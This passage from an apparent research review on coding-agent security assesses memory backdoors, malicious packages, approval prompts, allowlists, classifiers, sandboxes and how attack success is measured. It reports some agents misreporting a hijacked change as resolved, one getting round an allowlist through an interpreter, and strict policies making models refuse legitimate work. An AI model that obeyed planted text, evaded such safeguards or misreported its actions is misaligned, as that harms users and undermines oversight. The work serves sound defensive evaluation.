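Some harnesses save notes for the agent to read in later sessions, such as the user's preferences or how to build a project, so that the user doesn't have to explain them again. These notes look trustworthy because the agent or its user wrote them, but a note may contain no sign that its text came from a stranger's web page or repository. An attacker needs the agent to save a hostile instruction only once, because it stays in the notes even if the user deletes the repository it came from.

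There is less public evidence about memory than about the other routes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet's August work showed that attackers could keep their access by leaving backdoors in an agent's memory, configuration and tools. The article gives no success rate for these backdoors. None of the ten earlier benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues compared covers memory.

The usual way of testing may explain some of this neglect. Testers normally start each trial with a fresh copy of the agent so that one result can't influence the next, but this also erases anything an attack has left behind. A test of memory needs at least two sessions. In the first, the agent encounters the hostile text. In the second, the text is gone and the user makes an ordinary request, preferably in a different project, because a note the agent saved while exploring a stranger's code could affect its work on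 an employer's code. The tester should also check whether users can find and remove such a note.

### External services and packages

Agents install packages because a project lists them or because an error message reports that one is missing. Developers habitually trust the public package collections because they have installed thousands of packages from them without trouble. The agent usually has no chance to judge the code before the installation runs it. Khan makes this point about Cline's triage system, where the model received a request to install something but not the code that the installation would run.

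The altered version of Cline shows how small the change can be. When Cline's developers compared it with the previous release, they found only a new version number and one added installation step. The program itself was identical, so testing whether it still behaved normally would have revealed nothing wrong. The package also came from the official source under its correct name, so installing only from trusted publishers would not have protected anyone.

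Cline now attaches a record to each version that links it to the exact source code and build it came from. This should expose a version published with a stolen key, but wouldn't by itself expose altered files that had entered a genuine build. Cline has also stopped the jobs that hold its publishing keys from using the shared storage through which Khan expected an attacker to steal those keys.

To cover this route, testers can fill a private package collection with harmless packages that imitate malicious behavior. Some should do so from the first version, and others only in a later version, after the agent has installed a safe one. How the harness responds to the installation matters more here than the model's assessment of the package.

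Connected services pose a further risk when an agent can change them as well as read them. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent changed the company's domain records to send its web traffic and email to the attacker, then reported the issue as resolved. A sandbox on the developer's machine would not have prevented this if it allowed the connection to Cloudflare. Testers need to check the state of each connected service after a trial, because they might find no trace of the attack if they checked only the developer's machine.

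## How well do approval prompts, allowlists, classifiers and sandboxes work?

Hostile text can reach a coding agent by so many routes that no vendor can expect to keep all of it out, so vendors also need safeguards that work after the harness has loaded the text. In published tests, limits that the harness or the operating system enforces work better than warnings to the model. But the strictest limits also block a lot of legitimate work, and people who are asked to approve each action miss most of the dangerous ones.

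### What 40 products offer

Before running any attacks, Zhu and colleagues surveyed ten security mechanisms in 40 harnesses, 27 of them open-source and 13 closed. Two researchers and three language models separately rated each of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism, using official documentation and, when available, source code. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 cases and absent in 83. In the other 112, the evidence was missing or contradictory.

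Unresolved cases are much more common among closed products, where they make up 69 of 130 combinations (53%), than among open-source ones (16%). For filters that screen out planted instructions, the researchers couldn't settle the question for any of the 13 closed products. A customer relying on the same public material would know no more than they did.

Nearly half of the confirmed protections (83 of 175) are opt-in, so they do nothing until the user switches them on. This count leaves out auto-approve, one of the ten mechanisms, because it removes protection. With auto-approve included, 109 of 205 confirmed mechanisms are opt-in. Read-only mode is opt-in in 30 of the 31 harnesses known to have it.

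### How HarnessSecurity-Bench tests them

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine of the mechanisms in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. They left out audit logging, which records actions without stopping them. In each of the 23 tasks, the agent receives a legitimate coding request in an environment where they planted misleading text or malicious resources. The agent can always complete the request without carrying out the attack.

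One set of automatic checks measures how much of the requested work the agent completed. Another looks for effects of the attack, such as a deleted record or a dummy secret arriving at an outside server. The researchers switched one mechanism on and off while holding the other security settings fixed, and ran each task ten times per harness and setting. All 2,500 trials used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

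| Safeguard | Harnesses compared | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Utility without it | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of actions (auto-approve off) | 6 | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
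| Limits on file locations | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on outside tools | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Marking the project as untrusted | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Each safeguard had its own tasks and attacks, usually only two tasks, so these results don't show which safeguard works best. The different tasks and attacks are also why attack success without a safeguard ranges from 8.3% to 98.1%. The percentages are of individual checks, and a single trial can include several.

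Using one model made the comparisons fair but limits what they show about real products. The Claude Code results, for instance, come from Anthropic's harness running another company's model. A model that ignored more planted instructions would lower the figures in the "without" column and leave less for the safeguards to prevent. A more capable model might also find more ways around a restriction.

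### Training and warnings

Developers train models to prioritise instructions from the vendor and the user over text in files and tool results. This adds no approval prompts or restrictions for the user. But it relies on the model recognising planted text, which is hardest when the text looks like something the agent needs for its task.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, put identical hostile text in three places to test how much its location matters. In their scenario, an agent works on an application that depends on an outside service, which the attacker controls. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in 2.2% of trials when the text was in a project document, 57.8% when it was in a log, and 97.8% when the service returned it as an error message in direct response to something the agent had done. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini were 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3%, respectively.

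These trials used a simple research harness. The two models resisted attacks more often inside finished products, but Fu and colleagues' ten attacks still succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Two of the attacks failed every time on both products. When the researchers replaced explicit technical wording with blander language, the same two succeeded in 33% to 47% of trials, so the wording had contributed a lot to their earlier failure.

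Both models are now fairly old. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports far lower rates for newer Claude models, but against a different set of attacks.

A vendor can also put a warning in the standing instructions the model receives with every request. Fu and colleagues tried two versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. One was a general warning, which said that test failures and tool outputs might contain unsafe instructions and told the model to reject harmful requests. The other was a specific policy that listed forbidden actions, such as reading secrets, sending local data elsewhere and changing file permissions. They paired each attack with a legitimate request for a similar action, to find out how much useful work the model would now refuse.

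| Model | Warning | Attack success | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Specific | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Specific | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning did little to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had fallen for 98% of comparable attacks with no warning. The specific policy stopped most attacks, but only by forbidding whole categories of action. Neither model would add a genuine deployment key to a server, because the policy forbade the same step an attacker would want.

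One of the ten attacks leads the agent to install an untrusted package, which makes it especially relevant to malware. Under the specific policy, it still succeeded in 40% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It never succeeded with GPT-5.4-mini, but that model also installed the legitimate package in only 20% of trials. The researchers wrote the policy knowing which attacks they would run, so it would probably do worse against unfamiliar ones.

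Some harnesses add warnings only where they detect something suspicious. Zhu and colleagues could switch such a filter on and off in only one product, gptme. Turning it on reduced successful attack checks from 16 to 14 out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter looks for recognisable patterns of injection, but the attacks in the benchmark resembled ordinary steps in a developer's work.

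### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can protect the user only if the harness asks about the right actions and describes them accurately, and the user reads and understands the description.

In Zhu and colleagues' test, a second AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the agent's permission requests. Attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time with this reviewer and 95.6% with auto-approve on. Because no people took part, the result is closer to a test of an action classifier than of human oversight. Utility was 18.3 percentage points lower with the reviewer, a difference that depends on how many legitimate actions that particular model refused.

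The differences between harnesses are more informative, because all six had the same reviewer and the same model behind the agent. With review switched on, Gemini CLI let 3.3% of attack checks through and still completed 94.6% of the legitimate work. Qwen Code blocked every attack but completed half the work. Codex CLI completed 95.4% of the work but let 81.7% of the attack checks through. How much a reviewer can prevent evidently depends on when the harness requests approval and what the request includes, since approval protects only against the effects the reviewer is asked about (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026).

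Even an accurate approval prompt can be hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the raw command on one line and give less information about it than about a file change. A short, familiar command may run a script that could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found 31 in which the user had approved an action from a prompt that didn't explain its effects.

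### Why people approve dangerous commands

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts closely after answering too many of them. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%).

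Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in the session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, although testers who had seen many prompts may have differed in other ways from those who had seen few. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, before they had much chance to get tired of prompts. Reducing the number of prompts might restore that early level of attention, but it wouldn't make people careful enough to refuse most dangerous commands.

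The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer on her own machine. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was not disguised as a routine step, as a real attacker's would be. Anthropic published the study when it made a classifier the default in place of these prompts, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the choice of setting alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

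Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove much by itself, since most prompts concern safe commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention when a decision concerns work they care about, though they may reject plans because they want a different approach rather than because they sense danger.

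Many developers who review their agents' code carefully still approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent the profession, but the results don't support the idea that awareness alone will solve the problem.

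Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or permanently approved a shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it examined. A vendor that tests its agent with every prompt switched on and a diligent person answering is not testing it the way many customers use it.

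### Allowlists and denylists

A denylist, the reverse of an allowlist, blocks commands known to be dangerous. Both take little compute to run, are easy to explain, and need no attention from the user after setup. Both depend on the harness being able to predict what a command will do from its text.

In Zhu and colleagues' test, allowlists cut the average attack success rate from 98.1% to 50.0% and lowered utility by only 1.5 points. Results varied widely by agent. With their allowlists on, 18.3% of attack checks succeeded against Qwen Code, 23.3% against Claude Code, 80.0% against Codex CLI and 95.0% against gptme.

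In one trial with Qwen Code, the allowlist failed even though it worked as designed. The project's documents presented an unauthorised program as a required check, and the harness refused to run it. The agent finished the legitimate work, then ran the program through the Python interpreter, which was on the allowlist. The trial met every check for a successful attack and every check on the requested work, so the user would have received a correct result. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without running the program.

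An interpreter can run any code it is given, so allowing one is close to allowing everything. Developers allow them anyway because they use them constantly. Anthropic found that half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written their own rules for shell commands, and many of those rules allowed interpreters.

An allowlist can also fail because the harness misreads the command. The harness interprets the text to check it, then passes the same text to the shell, the program that runs commands. If the shell interprets the text differently, what runs is not what the user or the list approved, as happened with IBM's Bob. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public security advisories about bypasses of this approval step between July 2025 and October 2026, of which 113 concerned OpenClaw and 58 concerned ten mainstream products. The total reflects what researchers found and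 vendors published, not how often attackers used the flaws, but it is too high to treat Bob's bug as an isolated case.

In Zhu and colleagues' test, denylists cut attack success from 41.7% to 1.3%. Utility rose by 5.2 points, partly because one of the blocked attacks would have spoiled a report the user had asked for by copying a signing key into it. But these attacks, which also included deleting a database table, are the kind of danger that someone writing a denylist would think of, and a denylist protects only against dangers its writer foresees. gptme has a built-in denylist that users can't turn off, yet 40% of the attack checks succeeded there, which is close to the rate in other harnesses with no denylist.

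### Action classifiers

An action classifier is more flexible than an allowlist because it can use the whole command and the user's request. It also avoids the boredom that people feel when they review many approval prompts. It depends on a model being able to judge from the request and the proposed action whether the user would have agreed.

A classifier is itself a language model, so hostile text might mislead it too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to reduce this risk. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files or web pages that the agent has read, nor the agent's own explanations. A planted passage can still mislead the agent, but it can't reach the classifier directly. Withholding this material also means that the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. For example, when the agent tries to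 cancel a job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

Every classifier has to trade missed dangers against false alarms. Anthropic's classifier blocks an action only if a quick check flags it and a slower check, which reasons about the case, confirms the problem. In an early evaluation, the slower check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, in which the agent had gone too far on its own initiative, so it is weak evidence about planted instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

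A classifier is also a poor defence against a malicious package. Anthropic's default rules make an exception for installing packages that the project already lists, because the agent could hardly set up a project otherwise. If the attacker wrote the list, the classifier would probably allow the installation, and the harmful code would run even though the agent had done nothing unusual.

### Read-only mode and network isolation

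In read-only mode, the agent can inspect a project but can't make lasting changes. This suits a developer who only wants an explanation of unfamiliar code, as in PromptArmor's attack on Bob, but it is useless for most other work. In Zhu and colleagues' test, utility fell by 34 points, nearly all of it on checks that required the agent to change something. Successful attacks fell from 10 of 120 checks (8.3%) to one (0.8%). Because so few attacks succeeded even without the safeguard, the test is weak evidence of how well read-only mode would hold up against stronger attacks. Preventing changes alone also doesn't keep secrets from leaving the machine, since an agent can read a key and send it somewhere without altering a file.

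Network isolation blocks all outside connections, or all except those on an approved list. This keeps out malware that isn't already in the repository and prevents stolen data from leaving by a direct connection. With isolation on, the attack success rate fell from 57.1% to 0.8%, and to zero in five of the six harnesses.

Almost all of the 24.5-point loss in utility came from work that needed the network. Of the 162 additional checks that failed, 161 required a network connection, while results for local code barely changed. In one task, the agent had to install packages from a public collection, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Claude Code's network rules blocked access to the collection, which prevented both the theft and the installation.

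The restriction would therefore cause little trouble for a developer whose packages were already installed, but severe problems for one starting a new project. A rule that permitted access only to the package collection might have let the installation succeed while still stopping the data from leaving. But data could also leave through any permitted address. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised some of its designs after failures along permitted network paths.

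### Sandboxes

The operating system usually enforces a sandbox's limits on files and network addresses, so the limits apply to every program a command starts, however the command is worded. A sandbox therefore doesn't require predicting a command's effects from its text, which is what allowlists and approval prompts fail at.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. If it restricts only files, a misled agent can still send out any secret it can read. The agent can also regain network access by changing something outside the sandbox if only the network is restricted.

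Products that advertise the same limit can differ widely in how well they enforce it. Zhu and colleagues tested settings that restrict where an agent can write, using attacks in which a helper program changed or deleted files elsewhere. The setting cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme. It made no difference in Claude Code, where 97.5% of the attack checks succeeded either way, and almost none in Qwen Code. This is probably because some harnesses apply the limit only to their own file-editing tools, not to separate programs the agent starts. The documentation for all four products describes some form of restriction, so a vendor or customer can find out whether it works only by testing the product.

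Files that a sandboxed agent is allowed to write can also cause harm later. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven ways around the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In most of them, the agent stayed within its limits and wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used. The authors work for a company that sells protection against this, but the general point doesn't depend on its product. A test that ends when the agent stops will miss harm that happens afterward.

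Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because each new tool needs its own settings and anything that needs access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. A developer who loses an hour to a blocked connection may turn the sandbox off, just as she might turn off approval prompts.

### Human approval or isolation?

The best argument for human approval is that only the user knows what she wants. An upload command can look the same whether it steals a file or does the task she set, but a sandbox rule has to either permit or forbid it. Because of this problem, Fu and colleagues' specific policy blocked honest requests along with malicious ones. Isolation on the developer's machine also helps little once an agent has permission to change an outside service, as in Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration. Anthropic promotes its classifier as a replacement for routine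 prompts but still recommends that people review actions when the agent is changing important production systems.

Isolation is the better main defence against the danger of a downloaded program running on a developer's machine, because the user's knowledge only helps if she applies it, and the evidence suggests that she usually won't. If most people approve a plainly dangerous command within the first few prompts of a session, they are unlikely to catch one that appears in a project's documentation as a normal setup step. Limits on files and network addresses apply equally to every command, however many the user has already approved, and they also cover effects that the prompt didn't mention.

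Sandboxes and approval prompts can also support each other. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%, because users only had to approve actions that went beyond the sandbox's limits. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated different rules for when to ask, assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely, and found that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. Better descriptions of the actions might help too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were also less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without scrutiny, although this correlation may simply reflect differences between the developers.

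Zhu and colleagues changed one safeguard at a time in the main benchmark, so they did not measure how much protection the combination gives. Attackers would also adapt by concentrating on the few approval prompts that were left. Text like the passage planted for Bob could lead an agent to ask for network access as an ordinary part of setting up a project, and such requests are usually genuine.

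## How is resistance measured, and how far can a low figure be trusted?

Vendors and researchers usually measure an agent's resistance by its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts had succeeded against Claude Code running with an action classifier. Later that month, a security researcher made the same product run an attacker's code in most of his attempts. Both results can be correct, because a low rate is good evidence about the tested attacks and others like them but weak evidence about attacks invented later.

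### What a sound test contains

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether planted text can lead an agent to run malware. She asks the agent to fix a function that miscalculates dates, working on a disposable machine. She also plants text in a file the agent will need to read. The text is meant to get the agent to run a harmless stand-in for malware, which only writes a marker file to the disk. She decides in advance that the attack succeeds if the marker file appears. After the run, one script looks for the marker file and another checks whether the date function works.

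The legitimate task matters because a real user would have given the agent one, and because without it an agent that does nothing would look safest. The second script measures utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes. A vendor could reduce its attack success rate to zero by making the agent refuse to run any program, and that rate alone would not show that the product had become useless.

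Testers need to define exactly what counts as a harmful effect. An agent might mention the planted program, download it without starting it, or try to start it and be blocked by the harness. A tester who counts all of these as following the instruction will get a much higher rate than one who counts only runs that produce the marker file. Recording each stage separately is better because it shows the vendor where the attack stopped. If the model proposed the command and only an approval prompt prevented it, turning off that prompt would let the agent run the malware.

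The tester also has to confirm that the agent encountered the planted text, since an agent that never opened the file containing it hasn't resisted anything. In one of its browser tests for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calculated the success rate only from attacks the model had viewed, because different models may take different routes through the same pages.

*CodeIPI*, a public test of indirect prompt injection for coding agents, has 35 tasks with planted instructions and 10 without. The harmless tasks reveal false alarms, but ten are too few to measure the rate precisely. An agent that raised a false alarm on one harmless task in ten, on average, would still have a 35% chance of raising none in this test. The test runs in a container, an isolated environment with dummy secrets and no network connection. Cutting off the network keeps a test safe but also prevents downloads, so the agent will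 look more resistant than it is unless the tester counts attempted connections or puts a stand-in server inside the container.

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) judge success by the contents of files and application records after the run, because agents can reach the same result by different steps. They also require that the agent be able to complete the legitimate task when the malicious instructions are absent. If the task is impossible anyway, a low utility score is not evidence about the safeguard.

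### Why a refusal is weak evidence

A tester can score a chatbot on its reply because the harm is in the text. A coding agent does its harm through the commands it runs, which its reply only describes. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking which tools the agent had called, which commands had run and which files had changed, and ignored what the agent wrote.

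The researchers took unsafe operations, such as deleting files or running untrusted code, from an existing collection of 25 scenarios. They first asked each agent directly to carry out the operation. Another model then rewrote the request as an ordinary testing or debugging job that included the operation as a step. If the agent refused, or tried and failed, that model revised the request and tried again.

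Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused 28% of direct requests to run unsafe code and carried out 70%. After the requests were disguised and revised, it refused fewer than 8% and carried out 92%. For OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1, refusals fell from 17% to 2%, and completed operations rose from 80% to 97%. An agent's refusal of a direct request was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would carry out the same operation when the request was disguised.

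A low success rate also does not necessarily mean that the agent resisted. OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source agent, running with a small model, carried out only 6% of the unsafe code when asked directly. It refused 32%, and in the other 62% it neither refused nor achieved the effect. After the revisions, the share it carried out rose from 6% to 62%. The initial rate was low mostly because the agent was incompetent, and a vendor that switched to a more capable model could lose that protection without noticing.

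The unsafe requests came from the user, so these percentages don't estimate the risk from planted text. The models tested are at least about a year old. The paper's average refusal rates don't match the averages of the rows in its results, so its overall comparison of refusals with unsafe actions is less reliable than its results for individual products.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testers can run the same fixed set of attacks against every version of a product, which makes the tests easy to repeat and the results easy to compare. But a vendor may tune its safeguards to that set, even without meaning to, and attackers have no reason to stay within it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence.

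In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published an early demonstration of how much the measured risk depends on the attacks used. Working with its British counterpart, it tested how easily planted text could hijack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack from an existing benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack the testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but a vendor that had relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

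Ge and colleagues measured the effect of disguising requests separately from the effect of revising them. One agent, using GPT-4o, ran 60.4% of the unsafe code when asked directly. Disguising the requests without using feedback to revise them cut refusals from 38% to 8%, but raised the share of code run only to 61.1%. When the attacking model could also use feedback from each failure to revise its requests, the share rose to 93.7%. A test without that feedback would have missed nearly all of the increase.

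Even an attack success rate of zero can mean that the attacker is too weak. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0% in Anthropic's test of computer use, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version of the automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. That version succeeded against the same model 28% of the time on the first attempt, and in 78.6% of scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each.

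In the same set of tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in coding, even after 200 attempts. But when Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, for comparison with Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded at least once in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The difference seems more likely to come from a better attacker than from a much worse model, although Anthropic's published results aren't enough to confirm this.

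What a vendor means by "adaptive" also matters. For the coding test of Opus 5, Anthropic used Gray Swan's attacker, which had practised on the test scenarios against earlier models but hadn't had the chance to adapt to Opus 5 itself. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 might succeed in more than the reported 0.56% of attempts.

Anthropic argues that in other respects its tests are harder on the agent than real attacks are. The test attacker practises on the exact scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. The point about detection is less convincing for coding agents that anyone can install. An attacker can run her own copy of the agent on a popular public project, test malicious text in private, and plant it only once it works. But she still won't know what the user will ask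 for or which safeguards are switched on.

### What happens over repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. A rate that looks negligible for one attempt can become a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying.

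The formula can be compared with results in Anthropic's system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model before release. The first three rows below come from a benchmark of 1,130 fixed attacks in 28 scenarios, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The last two come from the stronger computer-use attacker.

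| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts (k) | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, fixed attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fixed attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use with added safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | Almost 100% | 57.1% |

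Every reported figure is lower than the prediction. Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5, because even a true rate of 0.15% at one attempt would give 2.2% after 15. The gap is much larger for Opus 4.6, where the formula predicts a 78.6% chance of success after only eight attempts. The January 2025 tests also fell short of the prediction. When the testers repeated their attacks 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%, but independent attempts would have brought it close to 100%.

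The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. Imagine two scenarios, one in which each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and one in which no attempt can ever succeed. The average rate is 5%, and for that rate the formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts. In fact the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the first scenario and never in the second, so the result is 50%. With m scenarios, each with its own success probability pᵢ, the correct calculation applies the formula to each one and then takes the average:

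P(k) = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Averaging the results calculated for each scenario always gives a lower figure than putting the average rate into the simple formula, unless all the scenarios are equally difficult. Attempts within a scenario can also be related. If one wording fails because the model detects the trick, a slightly different wording will often fail too. But if an attacker learns from her failures, later attempts can succeed more often than the first.

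Anthropic's detailed results for Opus 5 show differences between scenarios. In these tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the model had no additional safeguards.

| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Scenarios predicted if all were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% (about 45 of 8,000) | 13 of 40 | About 27 |
| Computer use | 0.54% (about 15 of 2,800) | 1 of 14 | About 9 |

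The two success rates are nearly identical, but the successes were distributed very differently. Attacks succeeded at low rates across a third of the coding scenarios, while every success in the computer-use test came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The average of 0.54% would greatly understate the risk to a user whose daily work resembled that scenario. A vendor should therefore publish the number of scenarios in which an attack ever succeeded, and preferably the success rate in the worst one.

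An attacker can make many attempts against coding agents without returning to the same victim, because text planted in a popular repository creates a new attempt each time another developer's agent reads it. If 10,000 agents read the text and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the expected number of successful attacks is 20. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, although the actual number could then vary much more. The estimate assumes an attack of average quality, and an attacker would presumably use her best one.

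### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code's auto mode relies on a classifier that checks the model's actions. Anthropic pairs it with a second layer, its prompt injection probes. These check whatever a tool returns for signs of planted instructions and raise a flag before the model takes its next step. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic announced the setting as a research preview and warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent was ambiguous. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had set a different default.

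Anthropic supported the change with two main results. In its own experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Separately, Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested the versions of Claude Code publicly available on 17 July. It used 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection that it had kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

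Keeping the scenarios secret strengthened this test, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned its safeguards to them. But zero successes in a sample don't establish a true rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly take the value of p at which this chance falls to 5% as an upper bound on the true rate. For large n, it is about 3/n.

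With 720 runs, the upper bound is about 0.4%. This assumes the runs are independent, but ten runs of the same scenario share the same planted text and task. If those ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 4%. The appropriate figure lies between the two and depends on how much the outcome varies between runs of one scenario, which can't be estimated from results that are all zero.

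The two results that Anthropic published can also be compatible, because in the Trajectory Labs test an attack had to mislead the model before the classifier had anything dangerous to block. Suppose planted text misled the model in 0.56% of attempts, as in the coding test of Opus 5, and the classifier then missed 11% of the dangerous actions. If the two failures were independent, an attack would succeed about 0.06% of the time, and there would be a 64% chance of no successes in 720 attempts. A classifier could therefore miss one dangerous action in nine and still be part of a system that stops every attack in a test. These rates come from different tests with different attacks, so the calculation is only an illustration.

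The assumption that the layers fail independently is also doubtful. If the harmful step looks like a normal part of the user's task, the model may propose it and the classifier may allow it for the same reason. The programmer Simon Willison gave the example of a project that presents a malicious package as a requirement for running its tests. He agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts, but didn't see how any version of it could prevent this attack. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

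Most importantly, both upper bounds assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that Claude Code will meet. Nobody can draw such a sample, because future attacks don't exist yet. If a new attack works in a way that none of the 72 scenarios covered, neither the 0.4% nor the 4% bound applies to it.

### Rehberger's result and Anthropic's response

On 26 August, twelve days after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks that got Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run code supplied by the attacker. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack succeeded in three of five runs. Rehberger tried a second variant in two configurations, and it succeeded in three of five runs in one and four of five in the other. Rehberger cautioned that these were small samples and not a general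 attack success rate.

Three successes in only five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Trajectory Labs' result. If the true rate for Rehberger's main attack had been 4%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would have been less than one in 1,000. He had evidently found a type of attack that worked far better than those in the commissioned test.

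Trajectory Labs measured the average over a varied set of scenarios, while Rehberger looked for a single attack that would get through. If his main attack were added as a 73rd scenario and succeeded in six of ten runs, the published rate would be six successes in 730 attempts, or 0.8%, which still sounds excellent. But an attacker needs only one such method, and anyone who knew of this one could use it on many victims and expect it to work more than half the time.

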